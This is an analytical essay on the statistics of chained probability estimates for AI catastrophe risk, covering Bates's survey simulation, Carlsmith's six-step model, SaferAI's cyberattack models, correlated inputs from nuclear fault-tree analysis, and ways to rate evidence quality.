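The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when it is used to combine the opinions of several forecasters. One advocate cited two large comparisons in which it predicted events better than the arithmetic mean or the median. It also limits the influence of one alarmed forecaster. If one person in ten puts an event at 50%, the arithmetic mean can't be lower than 5%, even if the other nine have excellent reasons to think the event is nearly impossible.

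Another argument concerns how each average responds to new evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the other side of the debate, describes someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. Suppose both experts then learn something that multiplies their odds of the event by ten. The geometric mean of odds becomes 25.1%, whether the listener combines the opinions before or after the experts update. The arithmetic mean becomes 36.8% if the listener combines them first, but 30.9% if each expert updates first.

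A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the listener should also change how much to trust each expert. The expert who said 10% had more reason to expect such news, so that expert should get more weight once it arrives. With the weights adjusted, both orders give 36.8%.

Which method is better depends on what the numbers represent. If each expert has part of the relevant evidence, neither method may be exactly right, but a rule that performs well on real forecasts is a sensible choice. If exactly one number is right and the listener doesn't know which, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean. The advocate who cited the forecasting comparisons makes the same exception, recommending the arithmetic mean for models whose assumptions can't all be true.

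Bates's simulation falls under this exception. The essay treats each synthetic estimate as the risk in a world people might live in, and only one of those risks can be the true one. The estimates also aren't anyone's forecasts, since each may combine answers from six different people.

To pool real forecasts, one could multiply each respondent's own six answers and take the geometric mean of odds of the resulting totals. Bates did this for a reader and got about 2.3%, close to the headline figure. But respondents also estimated the total risk directly, and the geometric mean of odds of those estimates is 23.2%. Using the geometric mean of odds therefore doesn't guarantee a low estimate. The result is ten times higher if one trusts people's overall judgements rather than their step-by-step answers, and the survey can't show which deserve more trust.

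### Does the Fermi argument carry over?

The essay's title refers to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, and Bates lists three features that the Fermi paradox and AI risk share. Both problems multiply conditional probabilities, both have inputs that may be uncertain by factors of ten or more, and both have one possible outcome that is radically different from the rest. These features produce a skewed distribution, but they don't by themselves make the mean a misleading measure of the chance of catastrophe.

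Bates borrows an illustration from Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex article on the paradox. In it, God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The expected number is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none, because the chance of that is one half.

In the AI model, the expected number of catastrophes equals the probability of catastrophe, because the catastrophe can happen at most once. A commenter illustrated this by changing the coin example so that heads means a 33% risk of extinction and tails means a 3% risk. The overall risk is then 18%, the mean of the two. The chain's output is already the probability being estimated, so the curvature that mattered for the empty galaxy doesn't arise.

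The Fermi effect would return if the same unknown risk applied to many separate opportunities for catastrophe. Bates notes that the model considers only one AGI, and that containing one system may not mean containing the next. With many systems, replacing the uncertain shared risk with its mean would overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe, as it did for the annual disaster risk. The correct figure would still be higher than the risk from a single system.

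### Is it useful to know that most worlds are low-risk?

Bates prefers to summarize the result by saying that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The overall risk can still be 9.7% because the other half of the distribution includes some very high values. Bates recommends preparing separate strategies for high-risk and low-risk worlds. If the risk is high, it might be worth giving up much of the economic benefit of AGI to avoid disaster. If it is low, governments could treat it more like natural pandemics, taking few precautions in advance and responding on a large scale in an emergency.

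In reply to a sceptical commenter, Bates compared the situation to buying a house. The estate agent warns that houses in the area have a 10% chance of an electrical fire each year. A builder later explains that houses wired by a bad electrician named Smith have a 50% chance, and the rest have a 1% chance. The buyer should want to know who wired the house, because the best precautions depend on it.

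For the average in this example to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. Suppose a fire would cost $300,000, rewiring costs $20,000 and removes the danger, and the buyer cares only about the coming year. A buyer who can't find out who did the wiring faces an expected loss of $30,000 and should pay for the new wiring. The geometric mean of odds, weighted by the number of houses, is 2.3%, which would put the expected loss at about $6,900 and wrongly lead the buyer to keep the old wiring.

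If the buyer can find out who did the wiring, it makes sense to replace it only if Smith did it. The expected cost, including the small risk of fire in the other houses, then falls to about $6,100, so the information is worth up to $13,900. If every house had a 10% risk, knowing the electrician's name would be worth nothing. The mean is the right guide for someone who has to act without further information, while the spread helps determine how much to spend on finding out more.

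For AI risk, it is harder to say what distinguishes one "world" from another. A commenter gave the example of a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from an urn. That could mean an even chance of a 1% or a 19% risk, or a 10% chance of a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of a 0.1% risk. The overall probability is the same, but the proportion of low-risk worlds depends on which unknown facts the analyst uses to distinguish worlds.

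Bates's survey collected single numbers, so it can't distinguish between respondents who gave the same answer for different reasons. One might answer 50% because the outcome depends on events nobody can predict. Another might answer 50% because they think the problem is either easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Some respondents told Bates that their views had two peaks and that one number couldn't express them. The simulated spread therefore measures how much respondents disagree with one another, which may be quite different from how uncertain any of them is about the true risk. The claim that about half of all worlds have a risk below 3% depends on treating the two as the same.

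The skew itself is less fragile. Multiplying several uncertain, largely independent probabilities produces many low totals and a few high ones, because a low value at any step pulls the total down. Bates found a similar pattern in reruns with other data. A funder can use the skew to look for the steps where better information would best separate high risks from low ones.

To find these steps, Bates compared the answers that produced simulated risks below 3% with those that produced risks above 35%. The answers about incentives to build AGI were almost the same in both groups, so more research on that step would do little to show whether the real risk is low or high. The largest differences were at step 3, on deliberate misuse, and step 5, on whether an AI that people have lost control of could disempower humanity. Bates recommends studying step 5 first, since a low value at step 3 would mean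 only that people were likely to cause the disaster on purpose.

Experts and other respondents also disagreed more about step 5 than about any other step, but Bates overstates its effect by attributing almost all of the gap between their totals to it. Putting the experts' 75.9% into the full sample's chain raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%, a little over halfway to the experts' 29.6%. How much research could resolve this disagreement depends on its cause. Experiments might show how well particular containment methods work, but they can't show in advance whether the companies that build AGI will choose to use them.

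## What is lost when related steps are treated as independent?

Multiplying the mean values of a model's inputs gives the right mean risk only if the inputs are unrelated. Inputs to catastrophe models are often related, because one unknown can affect several steps. If AI systems turn out to be harder to control than engineers expect, for instance, companies are more likely to deploy flawed systems, and those systems are more likely to do serious damage. Ignoring a shared unknown like this makes the estimate too low when every step has to happen, and too high when any one of several events is enough to cause the disaster.

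### The covariance term

Call the probability of the first step p, and the probability of the second step given the first q. If both are uncertain, the mean of their product is

E[pq] = E[p] × E[q] + Cov(p, q).

The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two inputs vary together. To calculate it, the analyst multiplies p's deviation from its mean by q's deviation from its mean in each possible case, then averages the products. In the earlier example of two inputs equally likely to be 20% or 60%, each is always 20 percentage points above or below its mean. The covariance is therefore 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 if they are high or low together and −0.04 if one is high whenever the other is low, which is why the mean risk was 20% or 12% instead of 16%.

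Dividing the equation by E[p] × E[q] gives the size of the error relative to the independent estimate:

E[pq] / (E[p] × E[q]) = 1 + r × (s_p / E[p]) × (s_q / E[q])

Here s_p and s_q are the standard deviations of the inputs, and r is their correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. The error is large only if both standard deviations are large relative to their means. Suppose p has a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If q has the same mean and standard deviation, a perfect positive correlation raises the mean risk by 25%. If q has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 4 points, the same correlation raises it by about 2%. Correlations with the last step of Carlsmith's chain, which he puts at 95%, therefore matter little unless that figure is much less certain than it looks.

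An analyst who fixes either input at its mean removes the covariance, even if the other input keeps its full distribution. The model then multiplies the other input by a constant, so the mean of the result is E[p] × E[q]. A longer chain works the same way, because the analyst can treat pq as a single input and apply the formula again to the third step.

Some steps are negatively correlated. If early AI accidents are common, governments may tighten their controls, so a high probability of damaging failures could go with a low probability that any failure leads to a permanent loss of control. Treating such steps as independent makes the estimate for the whole chain too high.

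### Components that share an unknown failure rate

The risk analysts George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described the problem for nuclear safety in 1981. Analysts often estimate the failure probabilities of several similar components from the same data. If the data overstate the reliability of one valve, they also overstate the reliability of an identical valve. This shared error is the standard case of a state-of-knowledge correlation. It exists even if the valves are in different buildings and can't affect each other, because it comes from the analyst's uncertainty about that type of valve.

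If both valves have the same unknown failure probability X, and their failures are otherwise independent, both fail with probability X². Deng gives its mean as

E[X²] = E[X]² + Var(X).

This is the covariance formula with two identical inputs. The variance is positive whenever X is uncertain, so squaring the mean of X underestimates the mean of X².

Collier and Reistle work through an AND gate with two events of this kind. Both events share one uncertain probability, which is lognormal with a mean of 0.10 and an error factor of 5, as in their standard example. Its variance is 0.016, so the mean probability that both events happen is 0.10² + 0.016 = 0.026. They got the same result from 20,000 simulated draws in which the two events always shared one sampled value. Multiplying the means gives 0.010, which is too low by a factor of 2.6.

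Part of that gap comes from the choice of distribution. About one draw in 450 from this lognormal curve is above 1, which is impossible for a probability, and squaring makes those draws contribute almost a fifth of the 0.026. Discarding them gives about 0.021, still more than twice the independent estimate.

For an OR gate, assuming independence makes the estimate too high. The chance that at least one of the two events happens is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.026 = 0.174, compared with 0.19 if the inputs are unrelated. When the events share an unknown probability, each still happens just as often on average, but they happen together more often, which leaves fewer cases in which only one of them does. Assuming independence therefore makes a set of backup systems look safer than it is, but exaggerates the chance that at least one of several separate threats will occur.

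Collier and Reistle point out that with an AND gate, the error grows quickly with the number of components and the width of the distribution. The table gives the factor by which the estimate that assumes independence is too low when all the components share one lognormal failure probability, with a mean small enough that values above 1 can be ignored.

| Error factor | Two components | Three components |
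|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 357 |

A simulation that samples the shared value correctly can still miss part of the effect. Nuclear plant models contain so many combinations of failures that the software usually discards those with an estimated probability below a cut-off, and it may do this before sampling. Suppose two valves share a failure probability with a mean of 1 in 100,000 and an error factor of 10. Multiplying the means gives a one in ten billion probability that both fail, but the correct mean is about seven in ten billion. If the cut-off is five in ten billion and is applied to the product of the means, the program drops the pair before sampling, so the simulation leaves it out.

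The state-of-knowledge correlation matters less if one event can disable both components. Suppose each valve has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, with an error factor of 10, and 5% of failures come from a shared defect that disables both. The shared defect causes 50 double failures per million demands. Separate failures of both valves add 0.9 per million without the correlation and 6.4 with it, so including it raises the total by only about 11%. Deng notes that in new reactors with many backups, such common-cause failures usually dominate the risk.

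Nuclear analysts have found the correlation especially important for accidents in which several valves in a row fail and let high-pressure coolant escape into pipes not built for that pressure. Guidance from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, covers the correlation alongside the regulator's advice on uncertainty.

### How sampling creates and destroys correlation

A simulation always assumes something about how its inputs depend on each other, even if nobody chose the assumption. Drawing each input separately assumes they are independent, while using one draw for several inputs assumes they are perfectly correlated.

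The same choice arises when the inputs come from several experts. Suppose two equally credible experts estimate the probabilities of three steps, and one answers 0.1 for all of them while the other answers 0.9. If the program keeps each expert's answers together, the product is either 0.001 or 0.729, with a mean of 0.365. If it picks an expert at random for each step, there are eight equally likely combinations. One gives 0.001, three give 0.009, three give 0.081 and one gives 0.729, for a mean of 0.125. All three answers are high in only one draw out of eight, instead of one out of two.

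The right method depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree about a single underlying fact, such as how hard it is to control advanced AI, then an expert who is right about the first step is probably right about the others too, and each expert's answers should be kept together. If they disagree about each step for a separate reason, an expert who is right about one step is no more likely to be right about the next, and mixing answers from different experts gives the better estimate.

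Mixing can also make the total too high. Suppose one expert gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two steps, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. They agree that the total risk is 9% but disagree about which step is likely to prevent the catastrophe. Neither believes that both steps are likely, but a quarter of the mixed draws combine the two high answers, which raises the average to 25%.

Bates's simulation also mixed answers from different respondents. Keeping each person's answers together raised the headline figure only from 1.6% to about 2.3%, but that figure is a geometric mean of odds, which is not very sensitive to this change. In the first example above, the geometric mean rises from 3.2% to 4.9%, while the arithmetic mean almost triples. The effect on the overall probability in Bates's survey could therefore have been larger than the rise from 1.6% to 2.3% suggests.

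### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, uses a method that keeps each expert's answers together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) develops the method mainly on cyberattacks. It calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying four inputs: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success itself depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and running malicious code there.

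The team first uses historical data and case studies to estimate each input for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. It then asks experts how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve every task in a standard test up to a given difficulty. The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss and revise their answers. The team fits a distribution to each expert's final answers for each input.

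For every draw, the simulation picks one expert at random and samples all the inputs from that expert's distributions. If an expert expects AI to help attackers at every stage, the high values stay together in the same draw. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts who estimate narrow parts of a scenario may have different mechanisms in mind, so their combined answers may not describe a coherent course of events. Drawing from one expert at a time avoids this problem where it comes from differences between experts.

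SaferAI's procedure doesn't capture correlations within one expert's own uncertainty. Suppose expert A puts the probability of each of two steps at either 10% or 30%, and expert B puts each at either 50% or 90%. Each expert gives the two values equal weight. Drawing every input separately from the combined answers gives a mean risk of 20.3%. Picking one expert for both steps but still drawing the two values separately, as SaferAI's procedure does, gives 26.5%. If each expert also believes that the two probabilities are either both low or both high, the mean is 29%.

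*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the inputs for one of them, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. The model had ten inputs and the team asked about five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates in each of the two rounds. To cover all nine attacks, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

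In the ransomware model, the human experts' answers produced a distribution of total risk so skewed that its mean lay above the middle half of the results. A few experts giving high values for several inputs at once would tend to produce this skew, but a wide, skewed range from a single expert could too. The simulated experts' distribution was less skewed, and in some cases they expected AI to increase total risk by less than a tenth as much as the human experts did.

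That difference arose mainly from the quantities in the model. The simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. Differences in the same direction compound when the model multiplies the quantities. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per success were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another than the human experts did, which Murray and colleagues suggest may reflect a lack of diversity among the simulated ones. If so, drawing from one simulated expert at a time will miss correlations that a more varied panel would have revealed.

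SaferAI's method leaves out a link that Murray and colleagues expect between the number of attackers and their chance of success. An attack that usually works should attract more people. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, and that 100 people will make one attempt each if it is 1%, but 500 will if it is 5%. Multiplying the means, 3% and 300 attackers, gives 9 successful attacks. The two cases actually give 1 and 25, so the correct mean is 13, or 44% more. The simulation may still include some of this link, since an expert who gives a high chance of success may also expect more attackers, but it won't if every expert treats the two questions separately.

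### Supposing that a step has happened

People often want to know the risk if some step happens, such as the risk of catastrophe if AGI is built. Setting that step to 100% and leaving the rest of the model unchanged can give the wrong answer, because the fact that the step happened is evidence about the other inputs.

Suppose a plant faces a flood that is equally likely to be deep or shallow. In a deep flood, the backup generator has a 90% chance of failing, and if it does, the crew has a 40% chance of failing to restore power in time. In a shallow flood, the figures are 30% and 5%. Averaged over the two depths, the generator's chance of failure is 60% and the crew's is 22.5%.

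Out of 1,000 deep floods and 1,000 shallow ones, the generator fails in 900 and 300. The crew then fails in 360 of the deep floods and 15 of the shallow ones. So once the generator has failed, the crew's chance of failing is 375 ÷ 1,200 = 31.25%. The general formula, where A is the first step, is

E[q given A] = E[pq] / E[p],

and here it gives 0.1875 ÷ 0.6 = 0.3125. The crew's prospects are worse than average because a generator failure makes it more likely that the flood is deep. The probability of a deep flood rises from 50% to 75%.

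Setting the generator's failure to 100% in a simulation, while still drawing the flood's depth at random, gives the crew a 22.5% chance of failing instead. That figure would be correct if a technician had switched the generator off for maintenance before the storm, because its being off would then be no evidence about the flood. Fixing a step at 100% is appropriate if something unrelated to the other inputs causes it. Someone who learns that the step happened without such a cause should condition on it, which means revising the other inputs in light of that fact.

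In a simulation, an analyst can condition on the first step by letting it happen or not in each draw, according to that draw's value of p, and keeping only the draws in which it happens. If she is working with single numbers, she can enter 31.25% for the crew from the start. This gives the correct total risk of 18.75%, and the total stays correct if she later sets the generator to 100%. Using the crew's plain mean of 22.5% would give a total of only 13.5%.

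Carlsmith means each of his probabilities to be conditional on the earlier steps. Changing the first from 65% to 100% raises his overall estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, which is the risk by 2070 if the systems he describes become feasible by then. The 7.9% doesn't apply if they become feasible later.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, which multiply to 77%. The 85% is his probability that the AI systems in the argument become feasible by 2070. He wrote that most of humanity's chance of survival comes from the possibility of having more time than he expects. Carlsmith asked how the numbers would change if AGI came after 2070. According to a published summary of Soares's reply, he would give much better odds in that case.

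The date AGI arrives affects the later steps in Soares's estimate, so removing the deadline from the first step means estimating the others again. Setting the first step to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives 95% × 95% = 90%, but this applies the risk from early arrival to the 15% of cases in which AGI comes late, which Soares is more hopeful about. Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive eventually and that the risk is 50% if it comes after 2070. (Soares gave no figure.) The overall risk is then 0.85 × 90% + 0.15 × 50% = 84%, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 16% instead of 10%.

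### Shared causes, copulas and bounds

If the analyst knows what links two inputs, she can add it to the model as a shared parent, a variable on which both depend. In the flood example, the parent is the water depth. For each draw, the program picks a depth and then uses the probabilities for that depth. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, diagrams of such dependencies with a probability table for each variable, partly because other people can inspect the assumptions.

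Earthquakes are a natural shared parent in nuclear models. Suppose one earthquake in ten is strong, and each of two pumps has a 60% chance of failing in a strong earthquake and a 2% chance in a weak one. Each pump then fails in 7.8% of earthquakes. If the failures are treated as independent, both pumps fail in 0.6% of earthquakes. Making earthquake strength a parent of both failures raises this to 3.6%.

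Even this estimate may be too low, because two similar pumps on the same floor will shake in much the same way. If one fails in a strong earthquake, the other is more likely to have failed too. Researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) developed a method for estimating how often components fail together in an earthquake of a given size, and how far this differs from what would happen if their failures were independent. A parent variable, such as earthquake size, accounts only for its own effect, and other shared causes can still link the inputs.

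Adding a parent also means estimating more probabilities. Giving Carlsmith's six steps one shared parent with two possible states would take thirteen probabilities instead of six: one for the parent and two for each step. Touzet and colleagues add that the network's structure is itself a strong assumption that analysts may find difficult to test. In SaferAI's cyber models, the AI system's test score is a shared parent because a more capable system can help with several stages of an attack. Murray and colleagues left out other shared parents, such as the attacker's skill, to keep the models simple.

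If the analyst thinks two inputs are related but can't say why, she can use a copula, a function that specifies how inputs vary together without changing the distribution of any one of them. In the most common version, the program draws two correlated numbers from a bell curve, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the corresponding input's distribution. With a correlation of 1, both inputs are always at the same percentile, and with a correlation of 0 they are independent. For two events with Collier and Reistle's distribution, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint probability of 0.016, compared with 0.010 if they are independent and 0.026 if they are fully correlated.

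Choosing the correlation and the type of copula is difficult because there is usually little evidence for either. Different copulas can give very different results even when the correlation between each pair of inputs is the same. For example, three components might have small failure probabilities with an error factor of 5 and a rank correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Rank correlation measures how closely the inputs' orderings agree. With a bell-curve (Gaussian) copula, the probability of a triple failure is 4.4 times the independent estimate. It is 9.3 times the independent estimate with a copula in which the three components share one value in half of the draws and are unrelated in the rest.

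An analyst who doesn't want to guess can calculate limits that hold for any dependence. *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic* (2022) treats dependence as something a fault tree calculation requires in addition to the failure probabilities, and its example is a pressure tank whose components have failure probabilities given as ranges. If only the overall probabilities of two events are known, a for the first and b for the second, the limits are

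max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b)

max(a, b) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, a + b).

If two events each have a 10% chance, the probability that both happen can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and the probability that at least one happens can be anywhere from 10% to 20%. Without an assumption about how the events are related, these limits are often too wide to be useful. Six events with an 80% chance each would all happen 26% of the time if they were independent, but without that assumption the probability could be anywhere from 0% to 80%.

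The upper limit can still be enough to answer a question, because a chain of events can never be more likely than its least likely event. If one necessary event has an overall probability of 0.01%, the whole chain has a probability of at most 0.01%, however the other events are correlated. This limit applies only to overall probabilities. Carlsmith's smallest values, the 40% at steps 3 and 5, are conditional, so an analyst can't use them as limits without first working out how likely those steps are overall.

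The limits are much narrower if each input is already conditional on the steps before it and the only doubt is how the uncertain inputs are related. The mean product of two inputs is highest when both are always at the same percentile of their distributions, and lowest when they are always at opposite percentiles, such as the 10th and 90th. For the inputs that were equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the mean is therefore between 12% and 20%, as calculated earlier. For Collier and Reistle's two events, it is between 0.4% and 2.6%. The correlation matters to someone who would act only if the risk were above 1%, but not to someone whose threshold is 3%.

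## What is lost when strong and weak evidence are treated alike?

Bates ran the simulation on the survey answers and also on the values that Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report had given for the six steps. To fit those values to the Future Fund's question, Bates set the probability that someone invents advanced AI to 100%, then multiplied the odds of every other step by 1.5, which brought the overall risk to about the fund's 15%. Bates called this version "Modified Carlsmith".

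Multiplying all the odds by the same number ignores how good the evidence for each step is. The overall estimate may be right even if the odds for individual steps are wrong, but anyone who uses those odds to decide what to research, or how new evidence should change the estimate, can make serious mistakes.

### The arithmetic of the check

Carlsmith's own values are enough to reproduce the two changes:

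| Step | Carlsmith's value | Step 1 set to 100% | Other odds also multiplied by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI systems become feasible | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 85.7% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 40% | 50.0% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 65% | 73.6% |
| 5. They disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 40% | 50.0% |
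| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 96.6% |
| Product | 5.1% | 7.9% | 15.2% |

At step 3, for example, 40% means odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 3 to 3, or 50%.

Bates warned readers that the multiplication was ad hoc and had no methodological justification. If Carlsmith meant any of his estimates to be correlated, the change broke the correlation, and if he had better evidence for some steps than for others, the change deleted that information. His evidence was in fact better for the first step than for the last. (Setting step 1 to 100% without revising the later steps also confuses fixing a step with conditioning on it.)

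The size of each correction depends only on the value that the step started with. If the odds of a step with probability p are multiplied by k, the probability grows by a factor of

k / (1 + (k − 1) × p).

With k at 1.5, a step at 10% grows by 43%, a step at 40% by 25% and a step at 95% by less than 2%. Steps 3 and 5 together raise Carlsmith's total by a factor of 1.56, and the other three steps by a factor of 1.23. Steps 3 and 5 contribute most of the increase because they have the lowest values, regardless of how well Carlsmith could support those values.

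By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if an event happens as if it doesn't multiplies the odds of that event by 1.5. Multiplying the odds of all five steps by 1.5 would therefore be correct for someone who had found one such piece of evidence for each step, given the steps before it. Bates had no such evidence, and used 1.5 because it produced a total near the fund's estimate.

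Bates's warning is also slightly too strong because the full check used a set of answers for each step, and multiplying all the odds by one number leaves the ratios between them unchanged. If two reviewers put a step at 20% and 60%, their odds differ by a factor of six, and they still do after the change moves the estimates to 27% and 69%. The simulation therefore kept the reviewers' disagreement at steps 2 to 6, and such disagreement is a rough sign of weak evidence. But it corrected disputed steps as much as agreed ones without any justification.

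### What a point value hides

Two inputs can have the same mean but very different evidence behind them. The beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, makes the difference easy to calculate. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a / (a + b). When an analyst observes comparable cases, she increases a by the number in which the event happened and b by the number in which it didn't.

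Beta(2, 3) and Beta(40, 60) both have a mean of 40%, but the first has a 90% range from about 10% to 75%, and the second from about 32% to 48%. If the event then happens in all of three comparable cases, the first mean rises to 5/8, or 62.5%, and the second to 43/103, or 41.7%. The same three observations multiply the odds by 2.5 for the first distribution and by less than 1.1 for the second, so no single multiplier could be right for both.

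In a single chain with unrelated inputs, the strength of the evidence doesn't affect the current estimate, because only the means matter, but it does affect how much the estimate should change when new evidence arrives. If the 40% at Carlsmith's third step rested on weak evidence, represented by Beta(2, 3), observing three cases in which the step occurred would raise his total from 5.1% to 8.0%. If it rested on strong evidence, represented by Beta(40, 60), the same three cases would raise the total to only 5.4%. A reader who sees "40%" in a table can't tell which update is appropriate.

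The same information helps show where to do research. One new case would move the weakly supported input from 40% to either 50% or 33%. It would move the well-supported one to 40.6% or 39.6%, which could hardly change a decision. The sum a + b is roughly the number of cases that the analyst's knowledge is equivalent to, which is five for the first input and a hundred for the second. Reporting that number beside the point value would preserve much of the information that the point value omits.

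### Sharing out a correction

Sometimes an analyst has good reason to think that a chain's overall probability is too low, perhaps because accidents have been more frequent than the model predicted. She then has to decide which inputs to raise. Suppose the chain has two unrelated steps, both estimated at 40%, and their product has to rise by half, from 16% to 24%. She has plenty of data for the first step, and a typical error would be about 10% of the value. The second estimate is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two. In logarithms, which suit proportional errors like these, the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.8.

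Equal scaling multiplies both steps by the square root of 1.5, which puts each at 49%. That moves the guessed step by a quarter of its standard deviation but the measured step by two standard deviations, which would be a surprising error in a well-measured quantity.

The method of least squares finds the least surprising correction. It measures each change in standard deviations, squares the changes, and looks for the pair with the smallest sum. If s₁ and s₂ are the two log standard deviations and the product has to grow by a factor of k, the change in the logarithm of the first input is

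ln k × s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²),

with s₂² on top for the second input. Here the guess takes 0.64/0.65 of the correction. It rises to about 60% and the measured step stays at about 40%. If both logarithms follow bell curves, this pair of values is about seven times as probable as the pair that equal scaling gives.

The calculation uses a bell curve in logarithms, which wrongly puts about an eighth of the guessed step's weight above 100%. For large corrections, the analyst should use the logarithm of the odds, which gives 40% and 59% with matching spreads.

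Equal scaling is the right correction only if the analyst is about equally unsure of every input. A shared error might seem to justify it in other cases too, since a forecaster who is generally too optimistic about AI will be too optimistic at every step. Correlated errors do change the result, because each input's share then depends partly on its correlation with the other. If the correlation is perfect, the shares are proportional to the standard deviations instead of their squares. The measured step would then have a share of 42% and the guess 57%, which is still far from 49% each.

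Bates's target of 15% left even more room for choice. With step 1 at 100%, Carlsmith's chain also reaches 15% if either step 3 or step 5 alone rises from 40% to 76%. Someone who believed the first correction would conclude that safe AI is much harder to build than Carlsmith thought, while someone who believed the second would worry about whether people could stop a system that had already done damage. We can't tell from the target which of them is right. Knowing which step has the weakest evidence isn't enough to decide where the correction belongs either. Step 6 may have the least thought behind it, but raising it from 95% to 100% would increase the total by only about a twentieth.

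### Ways to rate the evidence

An analyst can record the quality of the evidence next to each number. Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation for this in 1990, called NUSAP after its five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The first three are the value, what it measures and its range of error. The assessment is an overall judgement of how reliable the value is, and the pedigree describes how people arrived at it. In *Science for the Post Normal Age*, they argue that scientific facts vary in quality and that people who use science in policy should be able to see this.

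Assessors usually score a pedigree on several criteria, often from 0 to 4. They may rate how directly the available data measures the quantity, how much data there is, how rigorous the method was and whether anyone has checked the result independently. A failure rate from thousands of tests of the same valve would score near the top on all four, while an expert's guess about a machine that nobody has built would score near the bottom, even if the expert gave a narrow range. *Towards a Synthesis* describes three case studies with NUSAP and presents the method as a remedy for the partial view that purely quantitative methods give. A diagnostic diagram plots each input's pedigree against its influence on the result, so that influential inputs with poor pedigrees stand out.

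Roger Flage and Terje Aven, risk researchers at the University of Stavanger, developed a simpler scheme for offshore oil and gas installations. In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, they treat a probability as an expression of an analyst's uncertainty given her background knowledge K, so they write P(A|K) for the probability of an event A. Two analysts may both write 5% even though one has much stronger background knowledge. In their example, an analyst estimating the chance that a gas leak ignites has to use a crude model of how the gas spreads because she lacks the time or money for a better one. The probability she calculates doesn't show her low confidence in the model.

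Flage and Aven therefore rate what lies behind each number. The uncertainty is *significant* if any one of four conditions holds:

- people understand the phenomena poorly, or the models predict badly
- the assumptions are strong simplifications
- data are missing or unreliable
- experts disagree

Uncertainty is *minor* only if the phenomena are well understood, the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful and experts broadly agree. Anything in between is *moderate*.

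The analyst then rates how sensitive the conclusion is to the input. Sensitivity is significant if a relatively small change in the input would alter the conclusion, moderate if it would take a relatively large change, and minor if it would take an unrealistically large one. An input matters most when it rates highly for both uncertainty and sensitivity. Flage and Aven also have the analyst rate how much the input affects the damage once an accident has begun. For example, if gas leaks are rare, uncertainty about how the gas spreads may matter little for the total risk but a great deal for people near a leak. In later papers, Aven, Flage and others applied the same criteria to "strength of knowledge", which they rated as weak, moderate or strong.

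*Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) sorts whole analyses, rather than single inputs, into six levels by how thoroughly they treat uncertainty. The first level identifies a hazard, and the next three give a worst case, a plausible upper bound and a best estimate. The fifth is a full probabilistic analysis, and the sixth also shows uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Carlsmith's 5% belongs near the fifth level and Bates's simulated spread near the sixth. Readers can use the levels to see what kind of result to expect, but even a sixth-level analysis can contain an input that somebody made up.

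### A chain with measured and guessed inputs

In the earlier storm example, the chances of a power cut (10%), a generator failure (5%) and the crew failing to restore power in time (20%) multiply to 0.1%. Suppose the plant's owner will buy a second generator if the total is above 0.15%. Any one input would have to rise by more than half to change that decision. A sensitivity check that raises each input by half in turn gives the same total, 0.15%, all three times.

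The evidence may be very different, however. Say that the 10% comes from 600 years of combined records at similar sites, with outages in 60 of them. The generator failed in 10 of 1,000 test starts in ordinary weather, and an engineer multiplied that rate by five to allow for flooding. Nobody has any data on the crew. One engineer guessed 5%, another guessed 35%, and the analyst took the average. Flage and Aven's criteria give these ratings:

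| Step | Value | Uncertainty | Value that changes the decision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 10% | Minor: many reliable data | 15% | Minor |
| Generator fails | 5% | Moderate: good data, crude allowance for floods | 7.5% | Moderate |
| Crew fails | 20% | Significant: no data, experts disagree | 30% | Significant |

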